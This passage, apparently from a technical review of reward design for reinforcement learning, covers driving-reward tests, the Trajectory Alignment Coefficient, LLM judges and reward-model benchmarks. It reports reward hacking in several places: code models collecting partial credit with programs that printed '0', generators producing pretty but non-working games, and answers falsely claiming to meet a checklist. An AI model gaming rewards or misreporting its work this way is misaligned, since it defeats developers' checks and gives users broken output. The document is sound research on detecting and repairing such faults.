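The earlier driving example has returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, so the break-even success rate is 50 / 60, or 83.3%. A driver who crashes on one trip in seven and succeeds on the rest therefore scores higher on average than a parked car. The developers can then ask people whether they would accept that risk.

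The formula can also be used to calculate the crash penalty from the crash rate people would tolerate. If parking scores 0 and people would tolerate at most one crash in 100,000 trips, the penalty has to be 99,999 times the reward for success. That is about −1,000,000 instead of −50, a larger penalty than most people would guess.

The two driving rewards that had passed the preference-order test failed this one. To compare the rewards with human drivers, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* converts each break-even rate into kilometres per collision. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

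One objection is that a realistic penalty could stop the agent from learning at all. A beginner crashes often, so it may learn that the best policy is never to move. The paper suggests starting from a competent driver, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. The check should use the penalty's final value.

These two tests are part of a set of eight. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

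| What to look for | Finding for published driving rewards |
|---|---|
| Points for a way of driving instead of its results | At least 13 of 19 publications |
| A worse trip with a higher return | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Too much tolerance of risk | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes that a trained agent exploits | No catastrophic cases |
| Outcomes that the reward ignores, such as passenger comfort | Not counted |
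| Outcomes that the reward counts twice | Not counted |
| Tuning the reward by trial and error | All 8 publications whose authors described their process |
| An incomplete description of the task and reward | 9 of 10 publications examined closely |

The first fault is common because hints seem harmless. Designers gave points for staying near the centre of the lane or for not changing lanes, which usually goes with good driving. But penalising lane changes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The last fault blocks the other tests, because calculating a return requires details such as when a trip ends. For most of the publications, the researchers had to ask the authors for missing details.

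### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A single pair can reveal a fault in a reward but isn't enough to judge the reward overall. Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in 2025 for this broader check. A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour. The coefficient uses Kendall's tau-b to measure how well a person's preferences between pairs of trajectories agree with the order of the trajectories' returns. It ranges from −1 to 1.

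In the driving example, the four items to rank are a safe trip, staying parked, a certain crash, and the driver who crashes on one trip in ten. Of the six pairs, only the risky driver and the parked car are in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

The one wrong pair is enough to make the reward dangerous, even though the coefficient is respectable. The coefficient counts every pair equally, whether the mistake involves a scratch or a fatal collision, which is another reason to read the pairs that the reward puts in the wrong order.

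The trajectories should also start from the same situation, just as outputs should share a prompt. Designers often speed up learning by giving each situation a value, Φ, and adding a bonus for moving towards situations with higher values. In a standard version of this method, the bonuses cancel over a long run, except for one term:

new return = old return − Φ(starting situation)

If two trajectories have the same start, the term is the same for both, so their order can't change. If they start differently, the bonus can reverse their order, which changes the coefficient even though the best behaviour is the same.

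A small number of trajectories can be enough if they vary widely. Muslimani and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 54 rewards in a toy task, first with 1,200 trajectories and then with random subsets of them, and measured how similarly the two sets of coefficients ranked the rewards. The average rank correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. They chose the trajectories from agents at different stages of training, to include poor, middling and good behaviour. They used the task's own score in place of human preferences, so there was no rating noise. Human raters would have to judge more trajectories to give an equally stable result.

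### Two studies with practitioners

The study in which 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards was the first test of whether the coefficient helps people, and it used the same toy task. In the task, a simulated creature looks for food and water on a small grid, and its score is the number of steps it spends not hungry. When participants saw only the two formulas, they picked the reward that trained better 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a plot of the two rankings as well.

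Two features of the study's design favored the coefficient. Participants believed that a domain expert had ranked the 12 example runs, but the ranking came from the task's own score, the same score later used to judge which reward was better. And in 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, one was nearly useless. Agents trained on it averaged fewer than 2 steps out of 200 without hunger, compared with 30 to 52 for the other. The study shows that the coefficient helps people spot a broken reward, but it doesn't test the harder choice between two decent ones.

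Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners a more realistic task: setting the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should touch down on a pad. This time the preferences came from a person, one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better landing attempt in each. Participants saw 15 of the pairs and could adjust their weights as often as they liked. Six saw the coefficient after every change, and five did not. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward.

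Agents trained on the rewards from the coefficient group landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the control group (p = 0.042). The coefficient group also reported a lower mental workload. But the control group saw the returns for both clips in every pair, so its members could check whether their reward favoured the better landing. Because both groups were checking their rewards against human preferences, the study tests the benefit of a single summary score and can't show how much better checking is than not checking.

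The statistical evidence is also thin. The p-value comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results for individual participants show how much depended on a few people:

| Coefficient of the final reward | Landings on the pad | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0% | Control |
| 0.41 | 0% | Control |
| 0.42 | 0% | Coefficient |
| 0.61 | 0% | Control |
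| 0.62 | 100% | Coefficient |
| 0.64 | 99% | Control |
| 0.68 | 0% | Control |
| 0.73 | 17% | Coefficient |
| 0.75 | 60% | Coefficient |
| 0.76 | 100% | Coefficient |
| 0.81 | 99% | Coefficient |

One person accounts for the control group's entire 20%. Across all 11 rewards, the coefficient and the landing rate have a rank correlation of about 0.65, which supports agreement checks more than the comparison between groups does. A low coefficient was a reliable warning, since none of the three rewards with a coefficient below 0.5 produced a landing on the pad. The reward with the lowest coefficient gave the lander 20 points for crashing, a mistake that would have been caught by rereading the formula.

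The coefficient was a poor predictor of the outcome when it was between 0.6 and 0.75. The reward with a coefficient of 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It agreed with the human preferences better than most rewards did, but an agent that has never landed has little to learn from because it gets no points.

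## What can be done when a reward fails the check?

The way a reward fails the check usually suggests which repair to try. If a judge gives nearly every output a high score, its scale may need rewriting. If the outputs that the reward overrates share a fault it can't detect, the reward needs another measurement that can detect it. Developers can also change how they get a score from a judge, train a new reward on human ratings, or remove a part that does more harm than good. Rewriting a prompt takes much less work than collecting hundreds of human ratings, so it makes sense to try that first.

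### Rewriting the judge's scale

The reward in *CogEvol* includes two judges that score screenshots of learning pages from 0 to 5, one for visual design and the other for content, including whether the science is right. When the prompts didn't describe an ordinary page or a good one, the scores drifted upwards. The content judge gave full marks for scientific correctness to 91% of 500 pages from Qwen3.8-27B, the base model of the larger CogEvol generator. After the developers rewrote the prompts to describe each score level, the share fell to 3%.

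| Quality | Mean before | Mean after | Scored 4 or 5 before | Scored 4 or 5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 3.84 | 2.92 | 59% | 29% |
| Readability | 4.19 | 3.30 | 84% | 41% |
| Aesthetics | 4.49 | 3.28 | 92% | 47% |
| Following instructions | 4.60 | 3.52 | 94% | 52% |
| Teaching value | 4.24 | 3.49 | 89% | 59% |
| Scientific correctness | 4.88 | 3.54 | 97% | 65% |

Lower scores alone are not evidence of a better reward, because taking a point off every page would lower all the means without changing GRPO's advantages. The developers compared the scores from both sets of prompts with human ratings of 128 pages. The two judges' combined Spearman correlation with the ratings rose from 0.672 with the old prompts to 0.741 with the new ones, and their Pearson correlation rose from 0.609 to 0.715. When the developers ran the same prompts on an older judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, its Spearman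 correlation also rose, from 0.687 to 0.716.

The new scale may have its own problem, because no page now gets a 5 for any visual quality. Perhaps none deserves one, or perhaps no page could meet the description of level 5, which would waste part of the scale. Scoring a few pages made by professional designers would settle this.

### How much can 128 pages show?

The full reward, which adds several automatic checks to the two judges, had a Spearman correlation of 0.749, with a simple 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.82. This interval treats the pages as independent, but they came from only eight prompts, with eight pages per prompt from each of two models. Accounting for this would probably widen the interval. The simple intervals for the old and new judge prompts, 0.56 to 0.76 and 0.65 to 0.81, overlap heavily, though a paired comparison on the same pages would be more sensitive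 to a difference between them.

Part of the improvement may come from the new prompts separating the two models better. On the separate sets of 500 pages, the gap between the small and large models' average scores for scientific correctness grew from 0.68 to 1.17. Some of that gap could be bias, because the judge is the same model that wrote the stronger pages. The 128 pages form 16 groups of eight, each written by one model from one prompt, which is enough for a rough estimate of agreement within a prompt.

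The ratings seem to come from one person, so there is no way to tell how much another rater would have disagreed. The developers also picked the candidate prompt that agreed best with people, so its agreement figure is probably a little too high.

Small differences between judges are even harder to interpret. The full reward had a correlation of 0.773 with the older judge model and 0.749 with the newer one. The developers still chose the newer model, partly because its scores were more consistent. Over three runs on 500 pages, it gave the same score for scientific correctness every time on 56% of pages, compared with 46% for the older model. Consistency is a better reason to choose a judge than a 0.02 difference in correlation, but the newer model's score still varied on 44% of pages, and rewriting a scale doesn't remove this kind of noise.

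### Adding a missing measurement

CogEvol's generators also make educational games, which an early version of the reward judged from still pictures, like everything else. The developers trained the smaller generator in several rounds. In the first round, the training data included few games, and the game score didn't change. In the third round, games made up a third of the data, more than any other type of page, and their score fell by 12.1 points out of 100. The other types the developers had emphasised all improved.

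More training had made the games worse, which suggested that the reward was at fault. The reward did not depend on whether a game responded to the player or enforced its rules. Training had produced games that had attractive opening screens but did not work.

The developers added a browser test. A script opens each page, presses any start button, operates the other controls and records whether anything changes. The first version compared the page's text and layout before and after each action, but it passed unresponsive simulations that had a running clock. The current version first records what the page draws on its own, then counts only new drawing as a response. It skips controls that it can't operate, such as cards to drag into place, so that a game doesn't lose points for the script's limitations.

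They then retrained with the repaired reward, using the same starting point, data and schedule. The game score rose by 5.8 points instead of falling by 12.1, and the overall score went from 54.2 to 61.7. They also rescored a larger generator trained on the old reward. Its game score had fallen by 9.7 points according to the old judge, but by about 36 points, to 18.8, when measured with the repaired reward. Training with the same recipe on the repaired reward brought the score to 57.6.

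The repaired reward produced all these scores, so a generator trained on it had an advantage. Tests by hand are more independent evidence. Testers found 6 of 24 pages unusable in a build from before the repair and 3 of 30 afterwards, and all eight games in the second round were playable on entry. But the prompts differed between rounds, and chance could explain a drop of that size (p is about 0.16). There is strong evidence that the old reward missed broken games, but it is less certain how much the repair helped users.

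An agreement check could have found this fault if people had played the games before rating them and the developers had plotted the games separately. A few broken games would hardly affect the correlation in a sample of mostly simulations and diagrams.

Operating a page takes longer than looking at a picture of it. CogEvol's reward, which operates pages with a script, takes about 55 seconds to score a batch of 64 pages from the small generator. Letting a language model operate the browser is more flexible but slower. In *InterWebCoder* (2026), this took 214 seconds per sample and 39.9% of the training time. The model succeeded in only 65.8% of its tasks, so some failures may be caused by the model rather than the page.

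Rewarding a new measurement can also lower the score on an old one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, trained a page generator on scores from a model that operated each page and judged the result. On an automatic benchmark of small games, functionality rose from 56.1 to 60.5, but the score for looks fell from 81.5 to 71.3. The judge was also given screenshots, but its scores didn't account for pages becoming plainer as they worked better. The researchers then took points off any page that looked clearly worse than a reference page for the same request. The score for looks recovered to 82.3, and functionality ended at 58.2, still above its starting score.

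### Should a page that doesn't work score zero?

CogEvol's reward is one minus a weighted average of defects, each from 0 (no defect) to 1:

reward = 1 − (0.4 × visual + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × tablet + 0.1 × mobile + 0.3 × interaction) / 1.2

Suppose a page is dead but has defect scores of only 0.2 on everything else. Its reward is 1 − (0.18 + 0.30) / 1.2, or 0.60. A plain page that works perfectly but has defect scores of 0.55 elsewhere gets 0.59. Training on this reward would push the generator toward the dead page, so the developers added a gate, a rule that overrides the average and gives zero to pages with no working controls or a blank canvas.

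The gate gave zero to 18 of the 128 rated pages, but the human rater gave 13 of those some credit. *CogEvol* reports their average rating as 0.32 out of 5, which would be close to zero. However, it also describes the gap between the gate's zero and this rating as larger than the overall gap between the average reward (0.54) and the average rating (0.25), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.32 is therefore probably on that scale too, which would mean the rater scored these pages slightly higher than the average page.

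The developers kept the gate because its purpose is to stop training from rewarding dead pages, even at the cost of agreement. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give this argument a theoretical basis. In a simplified model of training, the push on each output is

push = probability of the output × (its reward − average reward)

A common, mediocre output can therefore gain faster than a rare, excellent one. Suppose 30% of a generator's pages are pretty but dead and get a reward of 0.5, 5% are excellent and get 0.9, and the rest get zero. The average reward is 0.195, so the push is 0.09 on the dead pages and 0.04 on the excellent ones. If the dead pages get zero instead, the average falls to 0.045, and the push on them becomes slightly negative while the push on the excellent pages stays positive.

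Shang and colleagues also trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, whereas rewarding only full success could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some other cases, half credit worked where rewarding only full success failed.

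Studies of code-writing models are also divided on partial credit. *Agnostics* (2025) describes a model that earned a reward of 0.2 for any program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The model learned to collect the 0.2, sometimes with programs that only printed "0". *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) instead gave credit in proportion to the tests passed, arguing that nearly correct programs contain useful information. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), partial credit made the reward smoother but didn't raise the share of problems solved. Much seems to depend on what earns the credit, because passing more tests is progress towards a correct program, but even a useless program can run without an error.

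A page that looks good but doesn't work is closer to the useless program, so the gate is reasonable. It is also fairly safe for CogEvol. It caught only about 22.5% of the small starting model's pages and 12.5% of the large one's, which left plenty of working pages to learn from. But the developers added the gate and the browser test together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the gate contributed.

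A gate also makes mistakes more harmful. While preparing training data, the same developers found that an earlier automatic check had rejected valid pages because it recognised only certain kinds of control, and they readmitted 4,412. The 13 pages that the rater credited are therefore worth rechecking by hand. If none of them work, the disagreement is intended, but if some do, the gate needs fixing.

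### Changing how the score is read out

A language model used as a judge assigns a probability to each possible score before writing one, and these probabilities can contain more information than the written score. Suppose it gives one edited image a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

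*UniWorld-V2* (2025), which presents an image-editing generator, compares ways of getting a score from a judge. People chose the better edit in each pair, and the table shows how often each method agreed with their choices.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One sampled score | 60.82% |
| One sampled score, after written reasoning | 62.37% |
| Average score, after written reasoning | 63.40% |
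| Existing trained reward model | 65.46% |
| Probability of "yes, the edit succeeded" | 67.01% |
| Average score, without reasoning | 74.74% |

All six percentages match whole numbers of pairs out of 194, which is probably the sample size. If so, the best method was right on 27 more pairs than the sampled score, which is unlikely to be chance. Its 15-pair lead over the yes-or-no method is more likely to be chance. The developers discarded items on which too few raters agreed, so every method may agree with raters less often on ordinary edits.

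Part of the gain may come from breaking ties, since averaged scores are rarely equal. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, judges scored each response in a pair from 1 to 5. Llama 70B gave the preferred response a strictly higher score only 50.1% of the time, and another judge did so only 16.9% of the time.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for why reasoning first made the average less useful. After reasoning, a judge often puts nearly all its probability on one score, so averaging adds little. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that averaging usually beat taking a single score, but that the best range of scores varied by judge and dataset. Developers should therefore compare a few ranges on their own rated sample.

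UniWorld-V2 also plots the rewards for edits that people had labelled good or bad. The average score separated the two groups better than the other methods did, but having only two labels makes this a coarse test.

A better read-out doesn't make up for a judge that is too weak. When the developers trained the generator on scores from a 3-billion-parameter judge, it exploited the judge and its edits drifted away from the original picture. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced the problem but didn't remove it. With both judges, the reward variance collapsed early in training, whereas with a 32-billion-parameter judge it stayed high. On an automatic benchmark, the generator scored 7.54 before this training, 7.66 after training with the 7-billion judge, and 7.74 after training with the 32-billion judge.

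The developers also made a repair for prompts such as "change the car to red", on which nearly every edit succeeds. They skipped any group whose average reward was above 0.9 and whose spread was below 0.05, so that GRPO-style scaling wouldn't magnify noise. The benchmark score rose only to 7.76.

Training another generator, FLUX.1 Kontext, this way produced edits that people preferred to the original model's. They also preferred the trained version overall to the stronger commercial version because it followed instructions better, although the commercial version had slightly better image quality.

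### Training a new reward

Sometimes the judge itself has to change. *RewardVerse* (2026) describes a video judge that already used detailed criteria and averaged scores, but its rank correlation with reference scores on 240 held-out examples was only 0.222. Further training of the judge raised the correlation to 0.458.

*IntelliAsk*, a system that writes questions about research papers, uses a reward built from human labels. The researchers first had each question rated on a five-point scale for whether it took effort to answer, cited evidence from the paper, and was grounded in the paper's content. A quarter of the way through, most ratings were 1s or 5s, so they switched to yes or no. The resulting reward can only be 0, 1, 2, or 3.

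Researchers labelled 572 pairs of questions and papers, and tested existing models on some of them. GPT-5 matched the labels 53% of the time on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash 37% and GPT-4.1 32%. Fine-tuning Gemini on the labels raised its match rate to 53%. The researchers then trained three small networks to predict the labels from the internal activity of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, which they left unchanged. This took under 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the result matched 72% of the labels.

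These percentages can mislead because most labels appear to be "no". In the ratings published for questions from reviewers and three language models, an equal mix of the four sources would have about 29% "yes" for effort, 18% for evidence and 29% for grounding. If the test set was similar, a program that always answered "no" would match about 75% of the labels, more than the trained reward did. The reward still learned something, since it matched over 70% of the "yes" labels and over 70% of the "no" labels.

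GPT-4.1's 22% for evidence is close to what a program that always answered "yes" would get, so its main fault may have been leniency. Leniency has little effect on GRPO if the model still ranks outputs in the right order. A rank correlation would have shown whether the existing models needed replacing or only a stricter scale.

The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter generator on the new reward, and experts rated its questions on more than 100 papers without knowing their source.

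| Source of questions | Effort | Evidence | Grounding | Total (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| o3 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| IntelliAsk | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

IntelliAsk scored below o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and far below human reviewers. With about 100 questions per source, its small lead over Gemini and its deficit to o3 could both be due to chance. The table doesn't include Qwen3-32B, the model IntelliAsk started from. In direct comparisons, though, IntelliAsk won between 81% and 96% of votes against three models, including Qwen3-32B. The annotators were the paper's own authors, so an outside panel would make the result more convincing.

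There is little sign that the generator had learned to exploit its reward. The reward gave IntelliAsk's questions an average total of 0.55, below the human raters' average of 0.66, and it underrated questions from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by similar amounts.

### When to drop a part

If a reward is a sum, removing a part can be enough. Suppose two parts vary equally, are unrelated to each other, and correlate with human ratings at a and b. Their sum then has a correlation of

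(a + b) / √2

Suppose a reward adds two uncorrelated parts at equal weight, and their correlations with human ratings are 0.5 and 0. The sum's correlation is only 0.35, so dropping the second part raises it to 0.5. Even if the second part's correlation is 0.1, the sum reaches only 0.42. Giving the second part a fifth of the first part's weight raises the result to 0.51, which is hardly worth the extra computation. Developers should make this comparison among outputs for the same prompt, and with the actual parts, because these are usually correlated.

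A weak part of a reward may just need fixing. *CogEvol*'s reward for slides combined a judge of content with rules about layout. At one point content improved while layout got worse, until 45% of slides had severely broken layouts. The cause was a bug in how the rules handled coordinates. Once the developers fixed it, content and layout improved together, whereas dropping the rules would have made the slides worse.

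Part of a reward can also be worth keeping even if it lowers the correlation with human ratings. Adding the browser test, the gate and the checks on smaller screens to CogEvol's two judges barely raised Spearman's correlation and lowered Pearson's. A developer who looked only at Pearson's would have removed these additions, and the broken games would have returned. A part that blocks a rare but serious failure should be tested on examples of that failure.

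### Rating outputs again after a repair

Testing many repairs on the same ratings favours those that score well by chance. If ten repairs are equally good and their measured correlations have independent errors with a standard error of 0.07, the highest-scoring repair will look about 0.11 better than it is, on average. In practice the errors are partly shared, which makes the effect smaller, but developers still need to test the chosen repair on ratings they set aside.

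Developers who repair a reward partway through a project should rate fresh outputs from the latest version of the generator, including the ones that the repaired reward scores highest. New ratings of old outputs aren't enough if the generator has changed. CogEvol's 128 rated pages all came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so their agreement with the reward is weak evidence about pages from a trained generator. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), as a generator was trained on a checklist-based reward, its answers increasingly included claims that they met the checklist, even when the derivation that the user had asked for was missing. By step 600, in 41.2% of groups of eight answers, every answer got full marks. When the researchers regraded answers containing such claims, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

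## Does agreement with human ratings predict better outputs after training?

A reward's agreement with human ratings predicts output quality well when developers use the reward to pick the best of several outputs, but less well when they train a generator on it by reinforcement learning. Rewards that agree poorly with human ratings have usually produced poor generators, but among those that agree reasonably well, the one with the highest agreement has often not produced the best generator. One likely reason is that training also depends on how much the reward's scores vary across the generator's outputs.

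### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In 2024, Frick and colleagues proposed a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations as a cheaper substitute for training. One half tests whether a reward model agrees with people, using 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 chatbots. For each pair, a visitor to the voting site Chatbot Arena had picked a winner. The other half tests whether a reward model favours correct answers, using 2,555 prompts with checkable solutions, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, and 32 answers to each prompt from a single model.

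With many answers to one prompt, we can test best-of-K selection, also known as best-of-N, by checking whether the answer with the highest reward among K is correct. The share of correct picks rises with K if the reward is good, but if it is flawed, a larger K also makes it more likely that the set includes an answer the reward scores far too high. When the reward model InternLM2-7B picked among answers from Claude 3 Haiku, its average score over five benchmarks was 0.565 at the best K but 0.462 at K = 32.

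To find out which measurements predict training results, the researchers trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt became "chosen" and a randomly drawn answer became "rejected". The researchers then trained each copy on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting generators, without knowing which was which.

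The table shows two of the measurements, both on harder prompts: how often each reward model picked the answer people preferred, and how closely its ranking of the 20 chatbots matched people's ranking. The Arena score comes from the votes on the trained generators. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.

| Reward model | Picked the preferred answer | Rank correlation over 20 chatbots | Arena score after training |
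|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (starting generator) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

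The choice of reward model made a modest difference. The best trained generator would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. Four of the nine finished slightly below the starting generator, though within the margin of error. The generator trained with the largest reward model came last.

Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model picks the answer people preferred, was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results. The rank correlation over chatbots predicted almost nothing. Skywork-Gemma-27B, for example, ranked the chatbots almost perfectly but was barely better than chance on single pairs. Ranking chatbots averages over hundreds of answers, which cancels mistakes about individual ones, whereas training uses the individual scores. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the work, Frick, Li and colleagues therefore suggest accuracy for choosing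 a training reward and rank correlation for choosing a judge to compare models. The finding doesn't count against rank correlation among outputs for the same prompt, which measures much the same thing as accuracy.

Nine reward models are too few to pin down the 0.77. A simple 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and the researchers compared dozens of combinations of measure and prompt category, so the best of them probably looks better than it is. The result also leans on two reward models. On the harder prompts in the table, accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena score, but without the two Athene models it drops to 0.28. (Some of the same researchers had built the Athene models, although the voters couldn't have known which generators had trained on them.)

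The researchers also tried summarising each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average. This raised the correlation to 0.80, but with nine cases the gain is too small to mean much. They argue that a generator can exploit a reward wherever it is weakest, so a good average doesn't make up for a bad category. This is still plausible, and *CogEvol*'s broken games are an example.

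Scores on RewardBench, then the most widely used benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with the Arena results. But the researchers had picked all nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so the comparison covers only the top of the range. It shows that small differences between high scores are a bad basis for choosing a reward, but it doesn't show whether a very low score is a useful warning.

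DPO on a fixed set of answers is also a milder test than online reinforcement learning, where the reward scores new outputs at every step. Here, all the scoring was done before training began, so training could not reinforce new kinds of answer that the reward overrates. Only the order of the rewards mattered, and shrinking every gap between them a hundredfold would have left the chosen and rejected answers the same. Accuracy also depends only on order, so this setup was about the most favorable one for accuracy to predict the outcome.

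### Selecting outputs and training on them

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests selection and online training with the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model scores four answers and succeeds if the only good one gets the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

For the selection test, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, which covered mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, among other things. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. A close relationship is what theory would suggest. If reward and quality are normally distributed and have a correlation of r among answers to the same prompt, picking the best of 16 raises average quality by

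gain = 1.77 × r standard deviations

The gain increases in proportion to the reward's correlation with human ratings, from 0.53 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.3 to 1.06 at 0.6.

For the training test, the researchers used 17 reward models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an online algorithm older than GRPO. Before training, the generator averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The lowest-scoring reward models gave worse results than the others, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good generators, about level with a DPO-trained version that averaged 60.3.

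Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than these. They had been trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the generator started from a Tulu model, though both descend from the same base model. Results were also worse when the reward model and the generator were trained on different sets of prompts. The researchers reran training with the mismatched reward models and a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting generator, but the gap remained. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, and advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe on a model from their own generator's family instead of downloading the finished reward model.

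It isn't clear why kinship matters so much. A reward model may judge unfamiliar text less reliably, in which case its accuracy on the generator's own outputs would be lower than its benchmark score. Checking agreement on those outputs could detect that. If the cause is something else, such as how widely the scores spread, checking only the ranking would miss it.

Two choices in the experiment may have made the reward models look more alike than they are. The researchers measured results on automatic benchmarks, which may miss things people would notice. They also reported each generator at its best point during training, so a reward that helped at first and then made the generator worse would look as good as one that kept helping.

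The human votes give some reason for caution about RewardBench 2 as well. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranks twelfth on it with a score of 75.8, but the generator that Frick and colleagues trained with this reward model did no better in the votes than the one they started from.

### Evidence from larger training runs

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in *Nemotron-Cascade*, based on building Nvidia's reasoning models with GRPO. Reward models with low RewardBench scores typically led to poor results after training, but the highest-scoring one did not always produce the best generator. The paper gives no figures for the low-scoring models, so this is closer to practical experience than to a controlled result.

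Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter generator with each of four reward models of different sizes. RewardBench scores rose from 92.0 for the 7-billion-parameter reward model to 95.2 for the 72-billion-parameter one. The generator trained with the largest reward model gave the best chat answers, as scored by ArenaHard, an automatic benchmark, with a correction for style. The generator trained with the smallest scored much higher without that correction than with it, because it had learned to write longer answers. This would have been hard to predict from a three-point difference on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that above a RewardBench score of about 90, a reward model's susceptibility to being exploited in this way matters more than a slightly higher score.

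They also found that training often became unstable or collapsed on prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on. They therefore trained the generator on a subset of the reward model's training prompts, which fits the finding about mismatched prompts in *RewardBench 2*.

A reward can also correctly predict improvement on one quality while training on it harms another. After training on the 72-billion-parameter reward model, an 8-billion-parameter generator's ArenaHard score rose from 71.7 to 89.9, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions such as a word limit, fell from 66.3 to 45.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a conflict between the answers people tend to prefer and strictly following instructions. High agreement with general preference ratings would not have predicted this loss, but a separate rating for following instructions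 might have.

When the rewards are closely related, their ranking by agreement with human ratings seems to better predict how the generators trained on them will rank. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained four judges from the same language model, Gemma3-12B, using different methods, then used each as the reward for 100 steps of GRPO on a small Qwen3 generator.

| How the judge learned | Judge's average on seven benchmarks | Generator: IFEval | Generator: AlpacaEval 2 | Generator: Arena-Hard 2 |
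|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (starting generator) | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| From human explanations only | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| From similarity to human critiques | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| From preference labels only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| From checklists based on human critiques | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The judge with a clear lead on the benchmarks also produced the best generator on all three tests. The other three judges are too close together for their order to mean much. They all made the generator slightly worse at following exact instructions, but its scores for general chat rose. Language models scored the two chat tests, so these results don't directly measure human approval either.

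### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on whether the better output gets the higher reward, and ignores by how much. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the distance matters too. They measure it by the reward variance for a prompt:

reward variance = average of (reward − mean reward)² over the generator's own outputs

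Differences between rewards are what drive the update. If all the outputs that the generator is likely to produce have nearly the same reward, training has almost nothing to push on. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the reward, no matter how accurate the reward is.

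Suppose a generator produces four outputs for a prompt, each 25% of the time:

| Human rating | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

Reward A orders all six pairs correctly, while Reward B gets one wrong, for an accuracy of 83%. But A's variance is 0.0005, a hundred times smaller than B's variance of 0.05.

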